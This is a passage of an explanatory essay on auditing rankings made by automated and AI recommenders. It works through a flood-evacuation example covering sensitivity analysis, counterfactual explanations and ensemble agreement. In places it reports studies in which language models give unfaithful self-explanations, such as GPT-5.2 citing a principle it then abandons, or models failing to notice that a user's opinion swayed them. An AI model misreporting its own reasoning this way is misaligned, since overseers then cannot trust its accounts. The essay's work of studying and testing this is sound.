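(In the first and third rows, each weight changes by its own random percentage, and the weights are then rescaled to add up to 1.)

A supplier could truthfully report that A stayed first in 99.7% of tests. But those tests start from the hidden weights, which the reviewer doubts. They show that A would almost always stay first if the weights were slightly wrong, but not whether 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 were reasonable starting weights.

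Considering every weighting isn't neutral either. It includes weightings that no emergency office would defend, such as giving economy a weight of 0.9. The results also depend on the number of criteria. One criterion gets more than half the weight in 75% of all weightings when there are three criteria, but in only 2% when there are ten, so a test with ten criteria would hardly ever represent someone who cares mostly about safety. Splitting one criterion into several changes the rank shares even if nobody's priorities have changed.

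The range therefore needs to be justified, just as a weight does. The 92% is useful if the people responsible for the evacuation put speed before safety and can explain why. It is much less useful if an analyst chose that order after seeing which plan it favoured, so the office should agree on the range before anyone calculates the result.

### Varying the data weights as well

A's speed score of 9 assumes hidden data weights of 0.8 for the traffic model and 0.2 for the records. With equal weights, the score falls to 7.5, and A's rank share over all weightings falls from 40% to about 27%. If the weights are instead based on the sources' past errors, the traffic model gets 0.2 and A's speed score is only 6.

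| Traffic model's data weight | A's speed score | Rank shares over all weightings (A / B / C) | Rank shares if speed ≥ safety ≥ economy (A / B / C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 9 | 40% / 60% / 0% | 92% / 8% / 0% |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 27% / 73% / 0% | 58% / 42% / 0% |
| 0.2 | 6 | 6% / 87% / 7% | 0% / 67% / 33% |

In the last row, under the agreed order of priorities, A goes from winning almost always to never winning. Plan C, which could not win under any criterion weights before, now comes first whenever speed has more than two thirds of the weight. C is as fast as A on these figures, and safer. A reviewer who tested only the criterion weights would have called A a reliable choice for anyone who puts speed first.

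### What one-at-a-time tests miss

If only the speed weight changes, from 0.5 to 0.45, A still leads B by 0.26 points. If only the traffic model's data weight changes, to 0.65, A leads by about 0.23. If both change, B leads by 0.08. Someone who tested one change at a time would miss this reversal.

This happens partly because two small losses add up. But the two inputs also interact, because the traffic model affects the total only through the speed score. Reducing the traffic model's data weight by 0.1 lowers A's total by 0.25 points when the speed weight is 0.5, and by 0.45 points when the speed weight is 0.9. It has no effect when the speed weight is zero.

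Sobol indices measure both kinds of effect. They extend the method that Paruolo and colleagues applied to league tables. Let Y be 1 if A ranks above B and 0 if it doesn't, and let X be the input of interest:

first-order index of X = variance of (average Y for each value of X) / variance of Y

total index of X = 1 − variance of (average Y for each setting of all the other inputs) / variance of Y

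The first-order index is the share of the uncertainty about the winner that would disappear, on average, if someone settled X alone. The total index, which includes X's interactions with the other inputs, is the share that would remain if someone settled everything except X.

In the flood case, if the speed weight and the traffic model's data weight each range from 0 to 1, and the ratio of the safety weight to the economy weight stays fixed, plan A beats plan B in 43% of combinations.

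| Input | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Speed weight | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Traffic model's data weight | 0.12 | 0.39 |

The first-order indices add up to 0.73. The other 0.27 comes from the interaction, which no test of a single input would find. If the office settled the speed weight first, 39% of the original uncertainty would remain on average, all of it from the data weight. A reviewer who saw only the data weight's first-order index of 0.12 might miss this and decide that the weight wasn't worth investigating. It is safe to ignore an input if its total index is close to zero, but a first-order index close to zero isn't enough.

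Like the rank shares, these figures depend on the ranges. If the speed weight were known to be 0.5, the data weight would account for all the remaining uncertainty. The simple version of the method also requires inputs that vary independently. Raising one criterion weight lowers the others, so this example varies only the speed weight directly and adjusts the other two to match.

### Why a stable ranking can have an unstable winner

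Published sensitivity tests often report a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings put everything in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated. A high correlation is good evidence that the ranking as a whole is stable, but weak evidence that the same option stays first.

*Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI* (Nathan, Guha and Kumar, 2026) ranked 14 language models by how well they planned. Each model wrote step-by-step plans for answering 500 questions about customer calls, such as how complaint rates differed between regions. Another language model graded the plans on seven measures, including whether each step used a suitable tool. The total score gives 70 points to measures of effectiveness and 30 to measures of efficiency. Within that split, Nathan and colleagues chose weights that made the best version of a plan outscore its earlier drafts.

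Nathan and colleagues then tried equal weights. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.934 with the original when the models had seen examples of plans being improved, and 0.894 when they had not. They conclude that the rankings are stable, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first under both sets of weights in both conditions.

The correlation alone would not have shown that. The usual formula is:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared changes in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

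Suppose the winner among 14 models drops to sixth place and the five models behind it each move up by one. The squared changes in rank add up to 25 + 5 = 30, which gives a correlation of 0.934, the same as in the first test.

Nathan and colleagues also tried ten random sets of weights. The lowest correlations were 0.736 with the examples and 0.503 without them. In the tests without examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet led Nova Pro by only 75.90 to 75.82 under equal weights. Claude must have lost first place in at least one random draw, because Nova Pro scored as high as 88.05 and Claude never scored above 85.74. All ten draws kept the 70:30 split between effectiveness and efficiency, so they don't show whether changing that split would affect the ranking.

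Changing the grading method had a bigger effect on the ranking than changing the weights. o3-mini came thirteenth out of 14 on the weighted score. When the grader instead compared each whole plan with a reference plan, o3-mini did best in the tests without examples, with 49.75% of its plans in the top two grades, against 19.80% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Testing different weights could not have revealed this change, because every weighting uses the same seven measures.

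When a list is long, a high overall correlation can hide even more changes in rank. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, scored 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 by how much material exists for building language technology. They gave models a weight of 6, text collections and benchmarks 5 each, parallel translations 4, and grammars and dictionaries 2 each. They then changed the weights at random 1,000 times, multiplying each weight by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5. The resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.989 with the original, and the lowest correlation was 0.955.

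Equal weights also left the overall ranking much the same, with a correlation of 0.959. But among the 518 languages that had originally scored between 10 and 20, the correlation was only 0.220, probably because equal weights double the combined share of grammars and dictionaries from a sixth to a third, so well-documented languages overtake ones that have a little more digital material. The overall correlation can't show this reshuffling because it covers all 4,559 languages with scores above zero. Randomly reordering only those 518 would lower it from 1 to about 0.9985.

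The random tests were also unlikely to find the problem. Within the range Massoud and Ahmadi chose, the only way to reach equal weights is to halve the weight for models and raise the weights for grammars and dictionaries by half. Equal weights are therefore at the edge of the range, where random draws almost never land.

The correlation also doesn't show whether the top of the list changed. Removing benchmarks from the index left a correlation of 0.999, but five languages dropped out of the top 20. Removing models lowered the correlation to 0.892, but all of the top 20 stayed there. Massoud and Ahmadi advise treating individual ranks as only indicative for languages that score below 50.

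A test of the flood plans should therefore report how often first place changes, which plan takes over and by how much. With three plans, the correlation is hardly worth calculating, because it would be 0.5 whether A and B swapped places or B and C did, and only the first swap would change the recommendation.

### How auditors examined one real ranking

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report *U.S. Space Command* (2022) examines a ranking that people made by hand in the Air Force's search for a permanent headquarters for the military command responsible for operations in space.

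In 2020, the Air Force scored 50 candidate communities on 21 criteria. The mission criteria were worth 40 points in total, the capacity criteria 30, and the community and cost criteria 15 each. The Air Force visited the six highest-scoring candidates, then sorted them into the top, middle or bottom third on each criterion. In January 2021, it announced that it preferred Redstone Arsenal in Alabama, which had come first in both rounds.

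GAO found that the Air Force had not documented its reasons for the weights. Space Command, which would work in the new headquarters, had some input but didn't set them. Officials told GAO that they had not weighted the criteria in the second round, but according to their documents, some counted more than others. The documents didn't always show how much more. The final justification described two mission criteria as the most important, yet an advantage on mission earned one point, the same as an advantage on cost or community support.

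The workforce criterion also changed meaning between the rounds. The score for available workforce first depended on technical occupations such as aerospace engineering, and later on experience in warfighting. The candidate with the lowest workforce score among the final six then moved into the top third. A reviewer who compared only the weights would have missed this change in meaning.

GAO rated the Air Force's sensitivity analysis "not met", the lowest of its five grades. The Air Force objected that it had run several such analyses, on the workforce, the cost of infrastructure and the distance to other space organisations. GAO replied that these had helped the Air Force refine its scoring and choose a method of comparison, but had not tested what would happen if key assumptions were wrong.

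One of those assumptions came into question days before the decision, when Space Command indicated that it might need about 1,000 people instead of 1,450. It might then have been able to renovate a building at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado instead of constructing a new one. That would have made Peterson more competitive, but the Air Force couldn't substantiate the lower number in time. If the Air Force had already calculated the costs for several staffing levels, it would have known how much the new figure mattered.

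GAO's examples concern assumptions such as staff numbers and the length of road to be rebuilt. An agency could probably test such assumptions without trying another set of weights, so a reviewer should ask it to test both. GAO did not judge whether Redstone was the right choice. The public version of the audit leaves out the candidates' scores, which the Defense Department considered sensitive, so outsiders know the main weights but can't calculate a break-even weight or a rank share, the reverse of the flood office's position.

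GAO reports that the Air Force later repeated the evaluation and confirmed its preference for Redstone in June 2023. The following month, the Defense Department announced that the president at the time had chosen Colorado Springs. GAO's *U.S. Space Command* (2025) found that the second evaluation followed some of the recommended practices but still had shortfalls. The 2022 audit's one recommendation was to write guidance for future decisions of this kind. According to GAO, the Air Force did so in March 2024, after both the second evaluation and the president's choice.

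## What does it show to ask what would have changed the recommendation?

A reviewer who wants to know why plan A came first can ask what would have had to be different for plan B to come first. The answer is called a counterfactual explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving such explanations to people affected by automated decisions. For example, a bank that refuses a loan to someone earning £30,000 might tell them that it would have approved the loan if they earned £45,000. The applicant then knows what the decision depended on without needing to understand the bank's software.

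A break-even weight is a counterfactual explanation in which the criterion weight changes. The same question can be asked about anything else the system uses, including a score, a data source or a word in the request.

### Finding the smallest change

As Wachter and colleagues define it, a counterfactual explanation gives the values that produced a result and a second set of values that would have produced a different one, with everything else held constant. Many sets of values usually qualify, so they look for the one closest to the original. Their method searches for the changed input x′ that minimises:

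λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, x′ is the changed input, f(x′) is the system's output for x′, y′ is the output the reviewer is asking about, and d is the distance between x and x′. The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises large changes. The search raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to y′.

In the flood case, let the output be A's lead over B, which is 0.6, and let the target be a tie. Suppose only A's speed score can change, and it falls by δ points. Each point lowers the lead by 0.5, so the expression becomes λ × (0.6 − 0.5δ)² + δ, which is smallest when δ = 1.2 − 2/λ. With λ at 10, the speed score falls by 1 point and A still leads by 0.1. With λ at 100, it falls by 1.18 points and A leads by 0.01. As λ grows, the fall approaches 1.2 points, which would leave A with a speed score of 7.8.

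A weighted sum doesn't need a search, because the reviewer can divide the lead of 0.6 by what each point is worth.

| What changes | Current value | Value at which A and B tie |
|---|---|---|
| A's speed score | 9 | 7.8 |
| Traffic model's speed score for A | 10 | 8.5 |
| Traffic model's data weight | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| Records' speed score for A | 5 | −1 (impossible) |
| A's safety score | 4 | 2 |
| B's safety score | 8 | 10 (the maximum) |

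If the system ranks options by a weighted sum, answers like these can reveal the hidden criterion weights. A loses its lead if its speed score falls by more than 1.2 points, its safety score by more than 2 or its economy score by more than 3. Dividing 1 by each of those numbers gives 0.83, 0.50 and 0.33, which are in the same proportions as the weights, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Wachter and colleagues recommend counterfactuals partly because they explain a decision without disclosing the system's workings, but a supplier who answers these three questions also discloses its weights.

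### Is the change smaller than the error?

The reviewer can compare each change in the table with how wrong the figure might be. Judging by its sources' past errors, A's speed score is typically off by 1.6 points. An error of 1.2 points is enough to remove A's lead, so the preference for A is fragile. If the errors follow a normal curve and all the other scores are right, the system would overestimate A's speed by at least that much about 23% of the time.

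The reviewer also has to consider the error in B's speed score. If the traffic model overestimates both plans' speed scores by the same amount, their order doesn't change. If the two errors are independent, the chance of a mistake large enough to reverse the order rises to about 30%.

A fragile preference may still be correct. The office could get a better estimate of A's speed, or treat the two plans as tied and choose between them on other grounds.

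B would need the maximum safety score of 10 just to tie with A, so an official who thinks the system has underrated B's safety can't reverse the order by proving it. That official would do better to question A's speed score or the weight on safety.

None of this shows how fast plan A really is. Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual describes only what the system treats as true, which may be false.

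### Changes that should not matter

Some changes should have no effect at all. If one of them reverses the order, the preference is unsound, however large A's lead was.

Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. For each of five students, they then looked for the smallest change to these inputs that would produce an average predicted grade. Changing the exam score was enough for the three white students, but for the two black students the smallest change was to raise the exam score and also change their race to white. This showed that the network was using race, which no one could have known from the predicted grades alone.

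A language model's output can depend on details that nobody would think to list as inputs. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built an automated investigator that looks for unexpected behaviour, edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing a function that picks random numbers. In 26 of 30 runs, it gave the range as 2 to 9 instead of the correct 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", which doesn't change what the code does, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 runs.

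Relabelling the flood plans, reordering them or renaming a district would be a similar test. If the names are real, a change in ranking may be justified, because the model's training data may include relevant facts about a district, such as that it has only one bridge. Invented names avoid this problem.

Each version needs many runs. If a system picks A half the time, the rates from 30 runs of each version will often differ by 13 percentage points by chance. Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as effective only if it changed the rate by at least 50 points, and as ineffective only if the change was 15 points or less. A reviewer might care about smaller effects, but would need more runs to detect them.

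### Why this plan and not that one?

People who question a plan usually have an alternative in mind. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed 15 people plans made by software and collected 168 questions about them. Almost 90% of the questions were about why the plan did one thing and not another. The most common kind, with 75 questions, was about why the plan included an action at all.

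A person can answer such a question by making the planner try the alternative. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) proposes a method in which software follows the original plan up to the disputed step, inserts the person's choice and has the planner work out the rest. The person can then compare the two plans. However, the planner may undo the inserted step and return to its original plan. Forbidding it to go straight back helps only partly, since it may rejoin the original plan several steps later. The comparison then measures what the detour adds to the original plan.

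Krarup and colleagues turn a user's question into a rule that the whole plan must obey. In their example, two warehouse robots called Tom and Jerry deliver two pallets in about 20 units of time, the fastest possible. If a user asks why Jerry drives from shelf 4 to shelf 5, the software forbids that move and plans again. Jerry would then have to carry its pallet the other way round the ring of shelves, which takes 16 units instead of 9, or leave the job to Tom. The user can keep adding rules until satisfied with a plan or an explanation, and can reject the planner's choice at the end.

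Suppose an official asks why plan A sends everyone over the main bridge instead of the hill road. The office forbids the system to use the bridge, and it produces plan E, which scores 7 for speed, 7 for safety and 6 for economy. Plan E totals 6.8, against 6.9 for plan A. Using the bridge gains 2 points of speed, which adds 1.0 to the total, and loses 3 points of safety, which subtracts 0.9. The official can then decide whether the extra speed is worth the lost safety.

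Plan E also shows that A's position was weaker than it looked. A led the second plan on the original list by 0.6 points, but it leads E by only 0.1, so a fall of 0.2 in A's speed score would bring E level. If E had scored 8 for safety, its total would have been 7.1 and the system would have preferred it to A. The system would then have missed a better plan, and no analysis of A, B and C could have revealed this.

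The answer still depends on how the system compares the plans. Fox and colleagues note that a plan that takes longer but costs less than another might be better or worse, depending on the relative value of time and money. A reviewer who hears that the alternative is "worse" should therefore ask for its score on each criterion.

Both methods were designed for planners that work from a formal list of permitted actions and can follow an added rule exactly. A language model might break the rule or write a weak alternative, like the throwaways Brender describes. The official should check that the new plan avoids the bridge, and might try to improve the plan before accepting a low score.

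### What counts as the smallest change?

The idea of a smallest change needs a way to compare points of speed with points of safety, and so has weights of its own. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that figure normally varies:

distance = sum over all figures of |change| / MAD

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the typical gap between a value and the middle value. The three flood plans score 9, 5 and 6 for speed, so the middle value is 6, the gaps are 3, 1 and 0, and the MAD is 1. For safety, the MAD is 2. Dividing each change by the MAD gives a distance of 1.2 for lowering A's speed score by 1.2 points, and a distance of 1 for lowering its safety score by 2 points. The smallest change by this measure is therefore in safety, although it was in speed when measured in points.

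Squaring the changes before adding them gives another answer. If only A's scores can change, the smallest change that produces a tie lowers speed by about 0.8 points, safety by 0.5 and economy by 0.3. Wachter and colleagues prefer not to square the changes because an explanation that changes only one or two figures is easier for people to understand.

The law school example was just as sensitive to the choice of distance measure. One white student had an earlier grade average of 3.1, an exam score of 39 and a predicted grade slightly above average. With plain squared distance, the smallest change that led the network to predict an average grade lowered the earlier grade average to 1.5 and barely changed the exam score. With the MAD version and the same network, the earlier grade average stayed the same and the exam score fell to 34.

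For an audit, I think it's best to measure each change against the figure's known error. To change the recommendation, A's speed score has to fall by 1.2 points, about three quarters of its typical error of 1.6. If the safety scores are typically off by half a point, A's safety score has to fall by four times its typical error. Speed is then clearly the weak point, and anyone who disagrees can check and dispute the error estimates.

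Another objection is that many counterfactuals fit the same decision. A supplier could truthfully report that B would need a perfect safety score to match A, which makes A look unbeatable even though it would lose if the system had overestimated A's speed by more than 1.2 points. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several varied counterfactuals, and a reviewer can also ask for the break-even value of every input. Some counterfactual methods can be made to give reassuring answers, so the reviewer, not the supplier, should choose which changes to test.

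Some counterfactuals describe impossible situations. Before Wachter and colleagues corrected for this, their method produced counterfactuals in which students had a race of 0.3, although race was coded as either 0 or 1, and one student had an earlier grade average of −1.6. They fixed the first problem by allowing only 0 and 1, and a better distance measure removed the second. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) goes further and trains the model itself so that its counterfactuals are plausible and change only the features a user has marked as changeable.

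That restriction makes sense for a loan applicant, who can't act on advice to be younger, but it could mislead an auditor. If the explanations for the law school network had covered only things students can change, they would never have mentioned race. An auditor should leave out impossible values, such as a score of −1, but keep changes that nobody could make in practice.

Holding everything else constant can be unrealistic too, because a faster route may also be more dangerous. Wachter and colleagues reply that one use of counterfactuals is to look for mistakes in the data, which can sensibly be treated as independent. This is fair for a typing error in one score, but less convincing for the traffic model, which supplies speed scores for all three plans and could be wrong about all of them at once.

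### Can a language model write its own counterfactuals?

Asking the system what would have changed its recommendation is convenient, but the answer needs testing. A researcher can change the case as the answer describes, give it to the same model in a new conversation, and check whether the recommendation changes.

In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) asked seven open models to rewrite cases so that they would produce a specified answer. Depending on the model, between 42% and 99% of the rewritten film reviews produced the intended answer, compared with 0% to 13% of the rewritten school mathematics problems. In one example, a Llama model had to revise a problem about a box of sweets so that its answer would become 25. The correct answer to the revised problem was 22, and the model answered 26.

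A reviewer who tests a changed plan in the same chat, rather than a new one, could get false confirmation. When Dehghanighobadi and colleagues left the original answer and the request for a revision in the conversation, one Mistral model's success rate on the mathematics problems rose from 0% to 86%.

Larger models are better at editing a text so that their own answer changes. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten models on film reviews and on whether one sentence follows from another. The smallest models' edits changed their answers in 4% to 51% of cases, averaged over three ways of asking, compared with 87% to 94% for the largest models.

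One of the three ways was to have the model list the words behind its answer and then edit only those. This usually moved the edits closer to the words people had marked as important, but it didn't reliably make them more effective. For the largest Qwen model on film reviews, the explanations looked more sensible to people but were less accurate about the model. The share of edits that fell on the marked words rose from 54% to 60%, while the share of cases in which the answer changed fell from 94% to 83%.

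An edit that changes a model's answer may be much bigger than necessary. Replacing every complaint in a film review with praise would change a model's classification from negative to positive, but a smaller edit might do the same. Checking whether an edit is the smallest possible requires knowing the model's answer to every nearby case, so Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) used very simple tasks in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. In one, seven models used only a person's age and education to judge whether that person earned more than $50,000. There are only 1,920 combinations, so the researchers could test each model on all of them and see exactly where its answer changed. The other two tasks concerned house prices and heart disease.

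| Request | Edits that changed the answer (income task) | Edits that were the smallest possible (all three tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Change the case so that the answer changes | 97% | 3% |
| Make the smallest change that does so | 36% | 15% |

When the models weren't asked for the smallest change, they made much larger changes than necessary. To make a house worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest house the task allowed in 46% of cases. When asked for the smallest change, the models usually made one too small to alter the outcome. A flood planner that behaved like this might report that A would lose if its speed score fell to 2, which is true but too large a drop to be useful. It might also report that A would lose at 8.5, when A would still win.

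Poor arithmetic doesn't explain the failures, since o3 made no mistakes in a separate test of measuring distances. Mayne and colleagues also read 30 samples of a DeepSeek model's reasoning, and in none of them did the model try to predict its own answer. Telling it to do so raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%. All seven models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

Karvonen and colleagues asked a more recent model, Qwen3.5-397B, a simpler question. They showed it a conversation in which the user had given an opinion, and asked whether its answer would have been different without that opinion. When removing the opinion did change the answer, the model never identified the effect. When the cue was a hint in a multiple-choice question, it identified the effect 19% of the time. Training on tens of thousands of tested examples raised these figures to 11% and 45%. Claude Opus 4.8,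 judging the same conversations as an outsider, identified the effect 32% and 62% of the time. A much smaller Qwen model almost always answered that the cue had mattered, even when it had not.

### The case for listening to the explanation

There is also evidence that models' explanations contain useful information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had five models predict how another model would decide a case similar to one it had already decided. They compared the predictions made with and without its explanation of the first decision:

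share of the gap closed = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For instance, an explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 79% closes 30% of the gap to perfect prediction. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap. They also helped more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that a model has access to information about itself that other models don't. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when they trained models to predict the effects of edits, so it is still unclear whether models have this access.

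In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found that explanations also help human readers, but that the size of the benefit depends on which changes the researchers test.

Even in the favourable study, between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the second case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive on and kill four men and making it swerve and kill four women. It let the car drive on, citing a principle of not intervening. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve. A reader who trusted the stated principle would have predicted that it would let the car drive on again.

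A reviewer can therefore use the system's explanation to decide what to test, but shouldn't treat it as a test result. Karvonen and colleagues say of their own prediction task that "one could just run the counterfactual instead of asking the model". Their full investigations, with 5 to 15 edits each, cost only about one or two dollars in fees for the investigating model, excluding the cost of running the model under study.

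If the flood system's explanation is that A won because of its speed, the reviewer can open a new session, lower A's speed score to 7.7, change nothing else and run the ranking several times. B should now come first. If it doesn't, either the explanation is wrong or the system isn't combining the scores the way the reviewer thought.

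## Does agreement among several models show that the ranking is sound?

An office can give the same problem to several plan recommenders and compare their rankings, instead of questioning one recommender more closely. An ensemble is a group of models, or of runs of one model, that works on the same problem.

### Trust without explanations

In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) want military commanders to rely on such comparisons. Hill holds a chair in management at the US Army War College, and Blair is an officer at US Army Cyber Command. They expect advanced AI to recommend plans that look like mistakes to experienced officers, as Grant's Vicksburg plan did to General Sherman. They argue that more original plans are harder to explain, and that an explanation that satisfies a commander may have little to do with how the system arrived at the plan.

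They therefore propose two checks that run at machine speed. In "calibration by consensus", a recommendation reaches the commander only if several independently developed systems, perhaps with different algorithms or training data, produce matching results. In "calibration by disagreement", a human looks for bias, bad data or erratic behaviour when the results conflict.

The idea comes from field artillery. A battery fires only when separately calculated firing data match within a tolerance. If the first round misses, an observer measures the miss and the crew corrects its aim.

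The comparison is useful, but it also shows what the proposal assumes. Two soldiers who calculate from the same wrong map reference will get matching answers and hit the wrong place, so the check catches slips in the calculation but not errors in the shared inputs. The distance between a shell and its target can also be measured after it lands, but when two recommenders disagree about a plan that nobody has carried out, the gap between them doesn't show how far either is from the best plan.

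The consensus check is also in tension with Hill and Blair's own example, because Sherman would have voted against Grant's plan. If most systems prefer the conventional plan, the check holds back the unconventional one and passes it to a human, who then has to judge it without a reliable explanation, which is the situation the proposal was meant to avoid.

### When a model disagrees with itself

The simplest ensemble is one model asked the same question several times. A language model picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most likely word.

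Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, gave five models a crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait and asked what the president should do. The models answered in their own words, 20 times in each simulation. Software scored every pair of answers for inconsistency, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. In a trial on other texts, replacing words with synonyms produced an average score of 0.08 and changing the meaning produced an average of 0.37, so Shrivastava and colleagues treated scores of 0.25 or higher as a real difference in content.

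At a temperature of 1, all five models scored well above that line. In one pair of GPT-4 answers, which scored 0.73, the first was to withdraw a damaged destroyer for repairs. The second was to speed up $200 million of automated defences and let crews use flares and sound cannons against Chinese militia boats.

Shrivastava and colleagues also reworded the prompt in 20 ways that kept its meaning, and set the temperature to 0 so that only the wording could change the answer. Rewording caused about as much inconsistency as random sampling at a temperature of 0.2 and less than sampling at 1, although their abstract suggests that it can cause more than sampling does. A supplier who sets the temperature to 0 can make a system look consistent even when a change of phrasing would alter its advice.

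Those models are long out of date, but some newer ones still change their answers from run to run. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put 9,514 prompts about nuclear policy to eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, five times each. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose among five options that ranged from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of these prompts, with rates ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of them, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. The options appeared in a new order each time, which may account for some of the changes.

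Consistency also depends on the question. The same models were consistent on 99% of prompts about whether a state should acquire nuclear weapons, because they nearly always answered no. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) found that, in a simulated opinion survey at a low temperature, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were almost perfectly consistent over ten runs, but GPT-5.4-mini was much less so.

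If a flood recommender ranks A first in only six of ten runs, its ranking is unstable, and an office would learn little from a single run. If it ranks A first in all ten, the ranking is stable but may still be unsound. In the escalation scenarios, Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often. Runs of one model also tend to repeat its mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of 0.91 between the errors in two answers from the same model.

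### When equally good models disagree

Auditors can learn more by comparing models that were trained on the same data and do equally well in tests. If these models disagree about a case, the problem has predictive multiplicity, the term used in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019).

Their smallest example has 100 past cases, which two yes-or-no features divide into four groups of 25. Four simple rules each get 75 cases right, so we can't choose between them by accuracy. Each rule is wrong about a different group, so any two rules disagree on 50 cases, and on every case one rule differs from the other three.

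Marx and colleagues measured the same effect in data on American defendants, where the models had to predict who would reoffend. A model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one gave the opposite prediction for more than 17% of people. Across all the models within that margin, the prediction for 44% of people depended on which model someone chose. Marx and colleagues also prove a limit:

largest share of conflicting answers ≤ 2 × error rate of the best model + difference in error rates

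If a recommender chooses wrongly between two plans 20% of the time, another with the same error rate could disagree with it up to 40% of the time.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained models that differed only in the random seed, a number that fixes chance elements of training such as the starting values. The models did equally well on ordinary test data but behaved differently on harder tests designed to resemble real use. This happened in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found that similarly accurate models could give conflicting predictions for up to about half of cases.

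Suppose the flood office trains two traffic models on the same road data with different seeds, and both predict past journeys equally well. The first model gives plan A a speed score of 9, and A wins by 6.9 to 6.3. The second gives it 7.5, and A loses by 6.15 to 6.3. The criterion weights and the evidence are the same, so the change in ranking comes only from the seed, which is not a good reason to send people over one bridge rather than another.

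Even one pair of models that fit the data equally well but support different plans is direct evidence that the data do not settle the ranking. Agreement among models can't establish in the same way that the data do settle it. If five retrained models all favour plan A, a sixth might not, and all six could have the same gap in their data.

The argument holds only if both models are equally good on cases like this one, because disagreement with a worse model shows very little. The argument also applies only to the data the models had, so a new road survey might settle the matter. Disagreement between models from different developers is less direct evidence, since the models may have learned from different data or may weigh speed against safety differently, and one may be better informed.

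A reviewer usually can't retrain a large language model, but a supplier can retrain a small component such as the traffic model. According to *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), a few models are often enough to reveal most of the conflicts if they differ in both training data and settings.

*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) tested equally valid medical models and found that they tended to be right on the cases where they agreed. This link between agreement and accuracy gives some support to Hill and Blair's second check. Sending the unstable cases to a doctor also removed the measurable conflict, but that was bound to happen because no conflicting cases were left. How strong the link between agreement and accuracy is depends on why the models agree.

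### What shared errors do to a unanimous verdict

Suppose three recommenders each choose between plans A and B, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of cases.

Now suppose they share a source, such as the traffic model, which misleads all three in 10% of cases. Their individual error rates are still 20%, so each must be wrong in about 11.1% of the remaining cases, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111 = 0.2. The share of cases in which all three are wrong becomes:

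0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111³ = 0.101, or 10.1%

An office that tested each recommender separately would see no difference between the two situations. The difference appears when it compares their verdicts.

| | Independent errors | Shared source |
|---|---|---|
| All three wrong | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| Unanimous verdicts that are wrong | 1.5% | 13.8% |
| Two-to-one verdicts that are wrong | 20.0% | 11.1% |
| All majority verdicts that are wrong | 10.4% | 13.1% |

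The shared source raises the error rate of majority voting only moderately, from 10.4% to 13.1%, but it makes a unanimous verdict about nine times as likely to be wrong. With the shared source, unanimous verdicts are less reliable than split ones, because a split occurs only when the source has not misled all three models. An office that sent only split decisions to a human would therefore leave the less reliable verdicts unchecked.

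More recommenders of the same kind wouldn't help. If ten of them used the traffic model, all ten would still be wrong in the same 10% of cases.

### Programs that failed together

Engineers tried using agreement as a safeguard long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that most of the programs produce. The method should be highly reliable if the programs fail independently.

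Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that condition. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 trial cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a version they had good reason to trust.

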